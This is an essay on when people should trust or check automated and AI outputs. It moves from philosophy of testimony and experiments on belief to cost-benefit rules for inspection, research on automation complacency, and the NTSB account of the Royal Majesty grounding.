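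In the original office, all 4 wrong decisions look exactly like the right ones, so a decision that looks normal has the same 2 per cent risk of being wrong as any other. The officer might still be justified in signing, but only because of the software's record. Seeing nothing wrong doesn't add to her justification, although it may well make her feel more confident.

This also changes what Fricker's requirement means for machines. A human speaker who is guessing may hesitate or contradict herself. The software in the original office gives no such signs, so an officer might monitor the screen carefully and still have no chance of noticing an error.

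### From average reliability to one case

When an output gives no sign of whether it is correct, accepting it has to rest on the system's general reliability. Durán and Pozzi analyse trust as reliance plus an "extra factor", such as good will or commitment. For AI, they treat reliance as depending on whether we are justified in believing that a system's outputs are scientifically valid. On this account, reliability supports the reliance part of trust, which matters most for the officer's question. Whether AI systems can supply the extra factor is a separate dispute.

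Durán and Pozzi compare two ways to justify accepting an algorithm's output without checking it. *Transparency* means revealing enough of the algorithm's inner workings for people to form beliefs about its output. Under *computational reliabilism*, people accept that the algorithm is opaque and look instead for indicators of reliability, including its technical robustness, its fit with established computer-based scientific practice, and the social processes through which scientists come to accept results.

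Computational reliabilism suits unchecked acceptance better than transparency does, because a user who studies the workings behind each output is checking it. But specialists often hold the indicators of reliability. Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, notes that engineers who want to make AI trustworthy concentrate on transparency and reliability, and asks whether these solve the problem for an individual user. A benefits officer may never see a robustness test. She might only know that her employer bought the software, which is evidence of its reliability only if her employer chose carefully.

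Suppose she does have good evidence that the software is right 98 per cent of the time. It may still err much more often for some groups, as with the self-employed claimants in the second benefits office. A more specific figure would help, but every claimant belongs to many groups at once, and for most combinations there are too few past cases to calculate one.

Even when the average does apply, it could justify the officer in accepting each decision, but it would not justify her office in acting as though all of them were correct, for instance by abolishing appeals. For each of the 200 decisions, she has good reason to think that it is right, but she also has good reason to think that about 4 of the 200 are wrong. These beliefs are consistent because the small risk of error in each decision adds up over the batch.

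The argument for default trust therefore succeeds for some machines, but only if someone has evidence that the system is reliable for cases like the present one and keeps that evidence up to date. The user must also be able to respond when something suggests that the evidence no longer holds.

### Epistemic vigilance

Philosophers and psychologists call this last ability epistemic vigilance. People depend heavily on communication, which exposes them to mistakes and lies. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) claim in *Epistemic Vigilance* that communication is still worthwhile because humans have a set of cognitive mechanisms for guarding against misinformation.

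*Caveat Usor* ("let the user beware") applies the idea to AI. It accepts that people can trust an AI system in Nguyen's sense, by not questioning what the system delivers in some domain. But it argues that nobody should trust one blindly, however well designed, because any judgement that something is trustworthy may be wrong.

Trust should therefore come with vigilance, which *Caveat Usor* defines as a disposition to suspend the unquestioning attitude, at least temporarily, when certain signs of malfunction or unreliability appear. The paper distinguishes this from actively looking for such signs, which would be incompatible with trust. A vigilant officer can sign renewals all morning without thinking about the software, but if three claimants then phone about the same mistake, she stops and checks some files.

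Vigilance in this sense is a compromise between Burge and Fricker. The officer can accept each decision without a separate reason, as Burge would allow, but she must be disposed to respond to signs of error, as Fricker requires. Vigilance also limits default trust without abolishing it. A person with default trust tends to deflect questions, and the more vigilant she is, the weaker the sign of error needed to make her stop.

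One objection is that people are bad at detecting unreliable sources. Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, note that researchers studying persuasion, lie detection and the judgement of character had independently found that people believe others too readily, and that distraction generally makes this worse. If vigilance often fails with human speakers, whom people have spent their lives learning to judge, it may do no better with software.

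### Whether understanding a claim involves believing it

Gilbert and colleagues proposed an explanation, based on Baruch Spinoza's account of belief, that would make the problem worse. Spinoza thought that people accept an idea in the act of understanding it and can only reject it afterwards, whereas René Descartes thought that they first understand it and then decide whether to accept it. If Spinoza was right, even a vigilant user can't withhold belief from the start. She has to undo a belief she already has, which takes effort, and an interruption could stop her.

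To test this, Gilbert and colleagues showed 35 students statements such as "A twyrin is a doctor", which supposedly translated words from Hopi, a Native American language, but used nonsense words. After most statements, the screen showed the word "true" or "false". On some trials, a tone sounded three-quarters of a second later, and the students had to press a button quickly. They later tried to recall which statements were true. In a second experiment, 20 students watched smiling men and learned whether each man's happiness was genuine, and tones again interrupted some trials.

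| What participants had to remember | Correct without interruption | Correct with interruption |
|---|---|---|
| True word meanings | 55% | 58% |
| False word meanings | 55% | 35% |
| Genuine happiness | 60% | 65% |
| False happiness | 65% | 35% |

Interrupting the students made them worse at remembering which statements were false, but not which were true, as Spinoza's view predicts. Gilbert and colleagues also considered whether the students had guessed "true" when unsure. When the students misjudged statements they had never seen, they called them false more often than true, which counts against a habit of guessing "true". They also took no longer to answer about interrupted statements than about uninterrupted ones, so they did not seem less certain of them.

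On some trials in the second experiment, participants learned that a smile was false before they saw it. The warning made no detectable difference, and Gilbert and colleagues suggested that people may be unable to adopt a sceptical attitude in advance. The evidence for this is weak because each participant saw only one interrupted false smile with a warning and one without.

In a third experiment, which used no interruptions, thirty students learned facts about an imaginary animal called a glark and then judged statements about it. Speed-reading a false statement made them more likely to accept it a few seconds later. They judged false statements correctly 75.5 per cent of the time if they had speed-read them, compared with 83.1 per cent if they had not.

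The effect can also influence practical judgements. In *You can't not believe everything you read*, Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993) gave participants crime reports containing false information about the defendant. According to the essay *Do We Believe Everything We're Told?*, the reports labelled the false statements as false, and some participants also had to watch for the digit 5 in a moving string of numbers. These distracted participants recommended almost twice as long in prison when the false statements made the crime sound worse as when they excused it. Participants without the extra task recommended 7.03 years in the first case and 6.03 years in the second.

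### Challenges to Gilbert's account

In *Believe It or Not*, Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) suspected that the choice of statements had produced the result. Someone who learns that a twyrin is not a doctor has nothing to believe instead, since "twyrin" could mean almost anything, whereas learning that a person does not own a television tells them something about that person.

They showed 20 students faces with statements of both kinds. Interrupting the students made them worse at remembering that a statement was false when the false version was uninformative, as with "this person drinks tea for breakfast", but not when it was informative. In a second experiment, 16 students read a statement and then decided whether a string of letters was a word. After "this person thinks that things turn out for the best", the string might be "optimist". The students took 626 milliseconds on average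 if they had learned that the statement was true, 698 if they did not yet know, and 721 if they had learned that it was false. If people automatically believed what they read, the first two times should have been about the same.

The plausibility of a claim also affects how people misjudge it. Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019), in *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, repeated the Hopi experiment with claims about the real world. When the claims were plausible, participants mistook false ones for true more often than true ones for false. When the claims were implausible, the opposite happened. *Plausibility matters*, which reports a preregistered replication with the same kind of change, concludes that people seem to register implausible statements as false from the start.

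In *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims*, Nadarevic and Bell (2024) showed 208 people 60 claims about fictitious products. Green badges marked some claims as true, red badges marked others as false, and 12 claims had no badge. A person could answer "true" because she remembered the badge or because she had forgotten it and guessed. A count of correct answers does not distinguish the two, so Nadarevic and Bell used a statistical model to separate memory from guessing.

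If people store only falsehoods with a label, they should remember red badges better than green ones. In the group that saw mostly true claims, the estimated probability of remembering the badge on a recognised claim was 0.62 for green and 0.66 for red. In the group that saw mostly false claims, it was 0.61 for green and 0.57 for red. Neither difference was statistically significant. The experiment is good evidence against the idea that people label only falsehoods, but participants were not interrupted, so it doesn't show how interruption affects memory.

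Some recent results still favour Gilbert. *Processing of veracity cues* found that people more often mistook information labelled false for true, a result it describes as partly consistent with Spinoza's view. Researchers also still apply the theory to AI. For example, *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* uses it to explain how people might accept online health information under stress or time pressure. It seems unlikely that understanding a claim always involves believing it, given the evidence from Hasson and colleagues and the work on plausibility. There is better support for the weaker claim that distracted people sometimes fail to register that a plausible statement is false.

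The experiments also differ from the benefits office in that most of them told participants which statements were false and tested whether the correction stuck. Nobody tells the officer which 4 decisions are wrong. The findings are more relevant to what happens after a correction, such as when the supplier announces that the software has misread a type of pension and an officer hears about it while answering the telephone.

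### Whether poor detection defeats vigilance

The challenges to Gilbert suggest a partial answer to the objection that people are poor detectors. People seem to compare what they read with what they know even when they are not trying to. *More than true or false* describes an experiment in which participants read simple statements and judged whether the last word was spelled correctly. They were slower to confirm a correct spelling when the statement was false, although its truth was irrelevant to the task. This kind of vigilance doesn't depend on skill at reading faces, so it can work on a machine's output too.

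Checking only the decisions that look odd can also be useful when an officer misses most of them. In the office where 3 of the 4 wrong decisions and 10 of the right ones look odd, suppose she notices only about a third of these. She would open around 4 files a day and find 1 error on average. If she opened 4 files a day at random, she would find an error about once every twelve days.

Telling people to be more vigilant may not achieve much, however. Levy's *In Trust We Trust* (2022) discusses hoax articles submitted to academic journals and a false identity on social media, and argues that we cannot intentionally reduce how much we trust in such contexts. These cases involve deception by people, and trust in software might be easier to control. But if his argument also holds for software, an office would do better to make signs of error easier to see than to ask its officers to be more suspicious.

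Automatic comparison also requires information to compare the output with. An officer who sees only the word "pay" knows nothing about the claimant that could conflict with it. If the screen also showed the claimant's rent, she could notice an implausible figure. Some errors would look normal even then. Signs of those errors have to come from outside the individual case, such as a rise in successful appeals, and they can make her vigilant only if somebody tells her about them.

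## When a check is worth its cost

An officer who responds to signs of error must still decide how strong a sign should be before she opens a file, and whether to open any files without a sign. To decide, she needs to compare the cost of a check with the loss it is likely to prevent.

Let *p* be the probability that an output is wrong, and *L* the loss if the error takes effect. If the officer signs without checking, the expected loss is *pL*. A check costs *c* and catches an error, when there is one, with probability *d*. Errors that she misses still do their damage, so the expected loss with a check is *c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L*. This is smaller than *pL* whenever

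*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

A check is worth making when the probability that the output is wrong, times the probability *d* that the check catches the error, times the loss *L* avoided by catching it, exceeds the cost *c* of the check. The break-even error rate is therefore *c*/(*dL*), and checking is worthwhile only for outputs that are more likely than this to be wrong.

The probability *p* should reflect everything the officer can see before she opens the file, so a warning on the screen changes it. The probability *d* depends on the officer and on the kind of check. If she opens the file but overlooks the mistake, she has spent time on the check and gained nothing. The cost *c* includes her time and any delay to the claimant, so anything that makes checking quicker, such as a good explanation, lowers it.

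The loss avoided, *L*, can be less than the full harm from the error. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model a worker who can hand a task to an AI system and choose how hard to check the result. When she catches an error, she has to redo the task herself, and she may get it wrong too. The extra work and the risk of another mistake both reduce what she gains from the check.

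### The benefits office in figures

Suppose that a check in the benefits office costs 4 euros and catches 75 per cent of errors, and that each uncaught error costs 300 euros. As before, 4 of the day's 200 decisions are wrong, but now the software puts a warning on 20 decisions, 2 of which are wrong. The other 2 errors are among the 180 without a warning.

| What the officer checks | Errors caught, on average | Loss avoided | Cost of checking | Net gain |
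|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | €0 | €0 | €0 |
| All 200 decisions | 3 | €900 | €800 | €100 |
| Only the 20 with a warning | 1.5 | €450 | €80 | €370 |
| Only the 180 without a warning | 1.5 | €450 | €720 | −€270 |

Checking every decision gains only 100 euros overall, because checking those with a warning gains 370 euros and checking the rest loses 270 euros. A check is worth its cost when the error rate is above 4/(0.75 × 300), or about 1.8 per cent. The error rate is 10 per cent among decisions with a warning and about 1.1 per cent among the others, so only those with a warning are worth checking.

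The best policy changes with the circumstances:

| Net gain per day | Check nothing | Check everything | Check only decisions with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | €0 | €100 | €370 |
| Error rate halves in both groups | €0 | −€350 | €145 |
| An error costs €3,000 | €0 | €8,200 | €4,420 |
| The warning appears at random | €0 | €100 | €10 |

When an error costs ten times as much, the break-even rate falls to about 0.18 per cent, and even decisions without a warning are worth checking. In the last row, the 20 decisions with a warning contain only 0.4 errors on average, the same proportion as the rest. Checking them gains a tenth as much as checking everything, because they are a tenth of the decisions and no more likely to be wrong. Selective checking can therefore be better than checking everything or nothing, but only if the warning separates the decisions well enough that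 one group's error rate is above the break-even rate and the other's is below it.

The 100 euros gained by checking everything could also easily disappear. If correcting each error cost 50 euros in staff time, the officer would lose 50 euros a day by checking everything but still gain 295 euros by checking only the decisions with a warning. If checking everything led her to reverse one correct decision a day, at a cost of 300 euros, the gain of 100 euros would become a loss of 200.

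### Checking all, some or none

Factories faced the same problem with parts from suppliers. The statistician W. Edwards Deming gave a rule for it in his 1986 book *Out of the Crisis*. As Baudin (2017) explains, the company divides the cost of inspecting one part by the cost of accepting a defective one, and should inspect every part only if the share of defective parts is higher than the result. This ratio is the break-even rate for a check that never misses a defect.

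SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) repeats two of Deming's examples. A television manufacturer paid 30 cents to test each integrated circuit, and repairing a set with a bad circuit cost 30 dollars, so testing would have saved money only if more than 1 per cent of circuits were bad. Only 0.015 per cent were, but the company tested them all, wasting almost 18 dollars on each 60-circuit set. In a department store, checking a transaction cost 25 cents and correcting a mistake later cost 500 dollars. Mistakes occurred in 0.1 per cent of transactions, above the break-even rate of 0.05 per cent, so checking every transaction was cheaper.

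Under Deming's rule, a company checks either all of the parts or none, because the rule uses the same probability of a defect for every part. If the company can sort the parts by some sign of how likely they are to be defective, it can apply the rule to each group separately.

A sign may also be a score rather than a simple warning. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) considers two checks on a language model's reasoning, an automatic score that takes few resources and a stronger check that takes more. Under the best policy, the user accepts outputs that score above an upper cut-off, rejects those below a lower one, and uses the stronger check only for those in between.

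There is some evidence that people use informative signs. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) describes an experiment in which people made decisions with help from a language model. Participants who saw the overall uncertainty of the model's output reported searching the internet 51 per cent of the time when the model was wrong and 40 per cent when it was right. Search rates for wrong and right answers did not differ significantly in the baseline condition, or when the display showed uncertainty for individual tokens, the words and word fragments that make up an answer. The overall estimate directed some searches to wrong answers, although participants still looked up many correct ones.

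The same comparison applies to how thorough a check should be. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives the rule that, in chains of AI agents, a deeper check is worthwhile if its extra cost is less than the loss it prevents by catching extra errors. Suppose the benefits officer could pay 10 euros instead of 4 for a check that catches 90 per cent of errors instead of 75. On a decision with a warning, the extra 6 euros would save 0.10 × 0.15 × 300, or 4.50 euros, so the quick check is better. If an error cost 3,000 euros, the thorough check would be better.

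### What random audits add

In the office where all 4 wrong decisions look like right ones, the officer cannot tell which files to check. Opening a file at random gains 50 cents on average, so a few random checks gain little by catching errors. They are useful mainly for the information they provide. An officer who opens no files may not notice that the software has got worse, and one who opens only files with a warning never learns how many of the others are wrong. SPC for Excel similarly qualifies Deming's rule by saying that a company that has stopped routine inspection must still inspect enough parts to know that the supplier's process is stable.

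Suppose that 1 per cent of decisions are normally wrong, which is below the break-even rate, and that the officer audits 10 random files a day. The audit costs 40 euros and avoids 22.50 euros of losses, a net cost of 17.50 euros a day. Then an update raises the error rate to 10 per cent. She would probably notice within a week or so, because she would find nearly four errors in 50 audited files, when she usually finds one every two or three weeks. At the new rate, checking every decision gains 3,700 euros a day, so learning of the change one day sooner would cover the net cost of about 200 days of audits.

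Audits are much less useful for showing that a particular batch contains no errors. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter, describes how companies inspect a random sample of a delivery and return the whole delivery if too many items fail. They can also sample administrative records. According to Baudin, Deming denounced this use of sampling as a waste of money that guaranteed defective products for some customers.

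*More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) calculates how hard it is to rule out a few errors in a long document. Suppose a document is equally likely to contain no false claims or exactly two. A reader who finds no errors in her sample must have checked 5 of 10 claims, or 40 of 80, to be at least 80 per cent sure that the document has none. An officer who finds nothing wrong in 10 files has therefore learned very little about whether the other 190 decisions that day are all correct.

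### Trust as efficient reliance

Ferrario, who co-wrote the account of simple and reflective trust, has since tied trust to the efficient use of monitoring. In *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Ferrario (2025) argues that people expect their reliance on AI to be appropriate, efficient and calibrated. Reliance is appropriate when people use the system's correct outputs and replace its wrong ones with their own judgement. It is efficient when they do this without wasting time or effort, and calibrated when it results from the system's actual capabilities.

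On this account, trust is a property of reliance that comes in degrees, and all reliance involves some trust. A person trusts a system more when she puts less effort into monitoring it (overseeing it and being ready to intervene), or when she becomes more confident that its outputs are accurate.

Ferrario's example is Bob, a lung specialist who uses an AI system to look for COVID-19 in X-rays. Bob accepts its correct predictions and rejects its wrong ones, but his colleagues do the same with much less effort. He reads the system's documentation, interrupts other doctors for second opinions, and has a data engineer build him a special interface. "You can never be too sure," he explains. Ferrario concludes that Bob's reliance is appropriate but inefficient, and that Bob trusts the system less than his colleagues do.

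Bob's extra effort seems wasteful under the checking rule, because a check has no immediate value if the person would have made the same decision without it. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) found similar waste when language models had to decide whether to test an imperfect partner. Skipping the test was the best choice in 32 of 74 scenarios. In one of these, a test that cost 0.30 reduced the expected loss by only 0.046, but six of the seven models chose it. Of 108 unnecessary tests, 61 would have been useless even if free.

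Bob's inquiries might still be useful later. Ferrario points out that what Bob learns may justify less monitoring in future, and that his trust can grow as he becomes more confident, even if hospital policy requires him to keep checking. Random audits can be defended in the same way, since they take effort now but help people learn when to check later.

Ferrario's account is harder to apply to an officer who signs everything unread. She does almost no monitoring, but this is efficient only if her reliance is appropriate. Ferrario concedes that users usually cannot tell whether a prediction is accurate when they must act on it. The checking rule requires only a probability of error, so she can apply it before she knows which decisions are wrong. Ferrario also acknowledges that the quantitative version of the theory still lacks systematic empirical testing.

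### When someone else bears the loss

The calculations so far count the full 300 euros, whoever loses it. Suppose an error causes the officer herself only 20 euros' worth of trouble on average, because few claimants complain. On a decision with a warning, a check saves her 0.10 × 0.75 × 20, or 1.50 euros' worth of trouble, but takes 4 euros' worth of effort. If she considers only her own trouble and effort, she will sign even these decisions unread, even if she is not lazy and has no illusions about the software.

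Huang and colleagues find the same problem in their model, where a worker decides how much to check based on her own gains and losses, although her institution has more at stake. She may delegate too much and check too little even when she knows exactly how reliable the AI system is. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about reviewing changes that an AI agent proposes to a website. When the consequences of a missed defect feel remote, a shallow review is rational, even for someone who means to be careful.

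Better software can harm the people who bear the cost of errors. Suppose there are no warnings and the officer checks all 200 decisions, letting an average of 1 error a day through. If an update halves the number of errors from 4 to 2, checking everything costs more than it saves. If she stops checking, both errors get through. The combined cost of errors and checking falls from 1,100 euros a day to 600, but the cost of errors alone, which claimants may bear, doubles from 300 to 600.

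Huang and colleagues suggest rewarding workers for checks that the institution can observe, and in their model this leads more workers to check. In practice, an officer could collect the reward by opening files and barely reading them. The institution may also undercount the losses. If the benefits office counts only its spending on appeals, it will leave out the harm to a claimant who loses her rent money and never appeals.

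### Unknown error rates, shared errors and fading skill

Users rarely know the exact error rate, but often they only need to judge whether it is above or below the break-even rate. In Deming's television factory, the two rates differed by a factor of more than 60. In the benefits office without warnings, the two rates, 2 and 1.8 per cent, are so close that the officer might need thousands of audits to be sure which is higher, but a wrong choice there costs only about 100 euros a day. Large misjudgements matter more. In the model of Huang and colleagues, workers who overestimate the AI system delegate too much, while those who underestimate it do more of the work by hand.

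The chance of catching an error can be even harder to estimate. Huang and colleagues illustrate one way to estimate it, using one clinician's diagnoses in 38 cases. The AI system alone matched the experts' labels in 36.8 per cent of cases, and the clinician using it matched them in 39.5 per cent. From these figures, which differ by only one case, they infer that the clinician detected about 9 per cent of the system's errors.

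The rule also treats each output separately, but errors often have a common cause. Suppose the benefits software makes no mistakes for 19 days, then misreads a new form and gets 80 decisions wrong on day 20. The average is still 4 errors a day, and checking everything still gains 2,000 euros over the 20 days. But an officer who opens 10 random files a day has about a 97 per cent chance of catching at least one error on the bad day. If she checks all of a day's decisions whenever she finds an error, her expected gain over the 20 days is about 16,000 euros. A few random checks are therefore a good way to detect a cluster of errors, though they would miss most scattered ones.

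Shared errors also weaken second opinions. An officer who checks the software's decision with another program that misreads the same form will almost never catch the mistake. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) models a similar problem in science, where some papers adopt an AI system's answer and a summary reports what most papers say. If careful authors are right 80 per cent of the time and more than 37.5 per cent of all papers adopt the AI system's answer, the summary is wrong whenever the AI system is, and everyone who reads it shares the error.

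The officer's chance of catching an error may depend on how often she checks. If she rarely opens a file, she may forget the rules or how to spot a misread document. In the office without warnings, checking everything is worthwhile only if she catches at least two-thirds of errors, so it would stop being worthwhile if her rate fell from 75 to 65 per cent. If she then stopped checking, she would get even less practice. Checking decisions with a warning would remain worthwhile unless she caught fewer than about 13 per cent of errors. Random audits could help keep her in practice, but only if someone tells her which errors she missed.

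## Automation complacency: when monitoring lapses

An officer may work out how many files she ought to open and then open fewer. Human factors researchers call this kind of lapse automation complacency, and they study it mostly in people who watch instruments for faults.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) found that most definitions of complacency share three parts: a person has to monitor an automated system, she monitors it less than some standard requires, and performance suffers, usually because she notices a malfunction late or misses it. An officer who doesn't open routine renewals is therefore not complacent if the benefit of opening them wouldn't justify the effort. Complacency also depends partly on luck, because performance has to suffer. If two officers are equally careless but only one officer's software fails, only she counts as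 complacent.

### The 1993 experiment

Accident investigators had blamed complacency for years before anyone measured its effects. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first laboratory evidence of these effects, from two experiments with 40 people who used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions.

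Participants used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred and, at the same time, switched pumps on and off to keep fuel tanks at the right level. An automated routine monitored the engine gauges and corrected abnormal readings, but it missed some, which participants had to notice and correct by hand.

The routine caught 14 of every 16 malfunctions at its high setting and 9 of every 16 at its low setting. The setting stayed constant for some participants and alternated every ten minutes for others. Participants with the alternating routine noticed about 82 per cent of the malfunctions it missed, compared with about 33 per cent for those with a constant routine. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

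The alternating routine's average reliability lay between the two constant levels, so that alone cannot explain why people monitored it so much better. More likely, each period of low reliability reminded them to keep watching.

When participants had only the gauges to watch, they detected failures very efficiently, whatever the reliability of the routine. They could evidently recognise a failure when they saw one. Trust in the routine does not seem to be enough to explain the misses either, because the people with a single task had the same reasons to trust it. (They also had nothing else to look at, so even a very trusting person would probably have kept an eye on the gauges.)

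The routine failed far more often than a real autopilot does. Even at its best it missed one malfunction in eight, so participants had regular practice at catching its failures. The exact detection rates are therefore a poor guide to how airline pilots perform, since pilots may go years without seeing a serious failure. The difference between doing one task and doing several is more likely to carry over to other settings. For example, a benefits officer who reads files carefully in a quiet room may miss errors when she is also answering the phone.

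### How attention moves elsewhere

Parasuraman and Manzey explain complacency mainly by how people divide their attention. People begin with some potential for complacency, which depends on their attitude to technology and on how reliable and consistent the machine seems. This potential has little effect until other work competes for their attention. In the 1993 simulation, the target drifted away whenever a participant neglected it, but the gauges usually needed no intervention, so watching them less was the obvious way to keep up with the other tasks.

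Usually, nothing bad happens when a person monitors an automated system less. She learns that she can safely do so, and her potential for complacency grows. Parasuraman and Manzey call this process *learned carelessness*. Noticing a failure can reverse it by reducing her trust, but she notices fewer failures when she monitors less.

Even long experience without failures can mislead people into thinking a machine doesn't need monitoring. If a machine fails on average once in 1,000 hours, someone who ignores it for 100 hours has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no failure. If none occurs, her record will look the same as that of a colleague who watched the machine throughout.

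People can learn the same lesson without any automation. *Complacency*, an essay by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, describes how a team of British track workers narrowly avoided a train near Doncaster in 2015. Earlier that day, they had walked back from their work site while trains were running. Nothing had happened, so they assumed they could do it again after lunch.

Parasuraman and Manzey argue that complacency and automation bias overlap because attention is central to both. A complacent person gives too little attention to the machine's performance, and a person with automation bias gives too little to evidence that might contradict its advice. Automation bias can lead to commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice, and omission errors, in which they miss problems the machine did not report. They also report that complacency affects experts as well as beginners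 and that simple practice does not overcome it. This fits the attentional account, since an expert busy with other work also has limited attention.

### Looking without noticing

Complacency seems to involve more than where people look, since it can persist when the automated display is in front of them. In the 1993 experiment, the gauges were at the edge of the screen. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997), in *Automation-Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, moved them to the centre and tested 12 people, who still monitored poorly when the automated routine's reliability was constant.

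Eye-tracking gives more direct evidence. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007), in *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks*, tracked the eye movements of 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots during an hour in a full simulator. The pilots looked at basic flight readings, such as speed and altitude, much more than at the displays showing what the automation was doing, and they often failed to notice when it changed mode. At other times they looked at the mode display but did not think about it enough to understand what the aircraft would do next.

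Experts also overlook things in plain view when no automation is involved. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) cites an experiment in which radiologists searched for lung nodules in a chest scan that also contained a matchbook-sized picture of a gorilla. Of the radiologists, 83 per cent failed to report the gorilla, although many had looked straight at it. The result shows that looking in the right place is poor proof that someone has checked, but it is not evidence of complacency, because the radiologists were not supervising a machine.

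An employer who tracked the benefits officer's eyes could therefore overestimate how closely she is monitoring. If she looks at the claimant's rent on the screen while thinking about the next phone call, she may not notice an absurd figure.

### How much monitoring is enough

In *Attention and Complacency*, Moray and Inagaki (2000) objected that researchers were inferring complacency from missed failures. A person with several tasks cannot look at every display all the time, so even someone who divides her attention perfectly will miss some signals. To show that she is complacent, researchers must show that she looks less often than an optimal observer would. In a passage that Aerossurance quotes, they complained that calling operators complacent amounts to saying we should "blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the system's design may be at fault.

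A simple model shows how much an optimal observer can miss. Let an automated system fail *f* times a minute, and let each failure show on a display for *T* minutes before it disappears. Each look at the display costs *c*, because it interrupts other work, and each missed failure costs *L*. If the observer looks at random moments, *r* times a minute on average, the chance that she misses a given failure is *e*^(−*rT*). Her expected cost per minute is

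*rc* + *fLe*^(−*rT*)

This cost is lowest when the share of failures that she misses is

*e*^(−*rT*) = *c*/(*fLT*)

provided that *fLT* is greater than *c*. Otherwise she does best by never looking.

Suppose there are 12 failures an hour, each visible for 10 seconds, and an observer loses half a point for each look and 60 points for each missed failure. Her best strategy is to look about 8.3 times a minute, which misses a quarter of the failures, or 3 an hour. If a better machine fails only 6 times an hour, she should look about 4.2 times a minute. She then misses half of the failures, which is still 3 an hour. A researcher who saw only that her detection rate had dropped from 75 to 50 per cent might call her complacent, although she made the best use of her attention in both cases.

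In this example the ideal amount of monitoring depends on the failure rate, but that need not be true of every task. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculated that the optimal monitoring strategy for a flight simulation with one automated task was the same however reliable the automation was. If that is right, the automation's reliability would not justify monitoring it less.

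The paper then applies the model to data from earlier work. Participants with constantly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently and fell short of the optimum, but they became more efficient over time, which the paper concludes does not fit with complacency. That conclusion seems too strong, because a person can improve steadily and still look too rarely. However, the inefficiency may come from looking at the wrong moments rather than too rarely, so the result does not establish complacency either.

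Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, measured checking directly instead of inferring it from missed errors. They gave 24 participants a simulated process plant and an aid that diagnosed its faults. They recorded which readings each person consulted before accepting a diagnosis, and compared these with the readings needed to verify it. Participants consulted too few, which is good evidence that they checked incompletely, even when the diagnosis was right. But complete verification is a stricter standard than Moray and Inagaki's optimal observer, who would skip any reading unlikely to be worth the effort of consulting.

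### Whether complacency explains anything

In *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel criticized the concept of complacency itself. They argued that, like other such concepts, it sounds scientific but mostly renames what it is supposed to explain. A pilot is said to have missed a warning because he was complacent, and he is judged complacent because he missed the warning, so no evidence could count against the explanation. They wanted researchers to break the concept into parts they could measure, instead of replacing one broad label with another.

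The history of the term gives them some support. According to Aerossurance, a 2012 conference paper by Gemma Innes-Jones found little agreement about what complacency was, with earlier writers defining it through boredom, overconfidence, contentment and a low index of suspicion, among other things. Investigators have still used the term freely. When Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch classified accidents and near misses involving track workers since 2005, "complacency and over familiarity" applied to 75 per cent of them. A category this broad is unlikely to help a railway decide which practice to change.

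Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) replied in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* that the concepts in their title are supported by a large body of experiments, yield falsifiable predictions, and help to distinguish problems that need different remedies. For example, a pilot who misses a warning because he is overloaded needs different help from one who trusts the system too much. Complacency is not in the title, but the same defence could apply to it if researchers can measure monitoring separately from its results.

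The 1993 experiment makes it hard to argue that every use of the term "complacency" is circular. It specified conditions in which people were expected to monitor badly, and they could have monitored well. The charge of circularity is much stronger when an investigator calls someone complacent knowing only that they missed a warning. Innes-Jones suggested that investigators ask instead whether the person failed to see the risk, or saw it and accepted it. This question is more useful because the answer varies between accidents.

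Investigators also have to apply a standard that people can meet. Sharpe (2025) argues in *The Sustained Attention Paradox* that perfect sustained attention is theoretically impossible for humans. If so, a job that depends on it is flawed no matter who does it.

### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

The *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), shows how a crew can carry out many checks and learn almost nothing from them.

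Less than an hour after departure, the cable to the ship's GPS antenna came loose. The GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from heading and speed, and the autopilot stopped correcting for wind and current. The wind slowly pushed the ship west. It ran aground near Nantucket Island at 10.25 the next evening, 17 miles from where the officers thought it was. It had been without reliable satellite data for about 33 hours, longer than the 24 hours Lee and See give. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

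The receiver indicated the change with one second of chirps and the letters "SOL" and "DR" in small type on its screen. It was in the chart room, behind the console where the officers did most of their work. An installer could have connected it to a louder external alarm, but nobody had.

The officers seem to have relied on a different alarm, which sounded loudly if the position the autopilot calculated by dead reckoning differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. This alarm had worked on earlier voyages when the GPS signal was poor. But once the GPS receiver was using dead reckoning too, both calculations used the same compass and speed readings, so they agreed and the alarm did not sound while the ship drifted for miles.

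The captain required his officers to plot the ship's position by hand every hour. They took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so each plot agreed with the electronic map, which used the same data. The officers all knew what "SOL" and "DR" meant, but they testified that they had not seen the letters before the grounding, even though they had been reading numbers off the same small screen. The NTSB concluded that they had copied the coordinates without paying attention to the warning beside them.

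The depth alarm also failed, for a more ordinary reason. The officers normally set it to sound when there were less than 3 metres of water under the keel, but it was still at 0 metres, the setting they used in harbour. At 3 metres, it might have warned them as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

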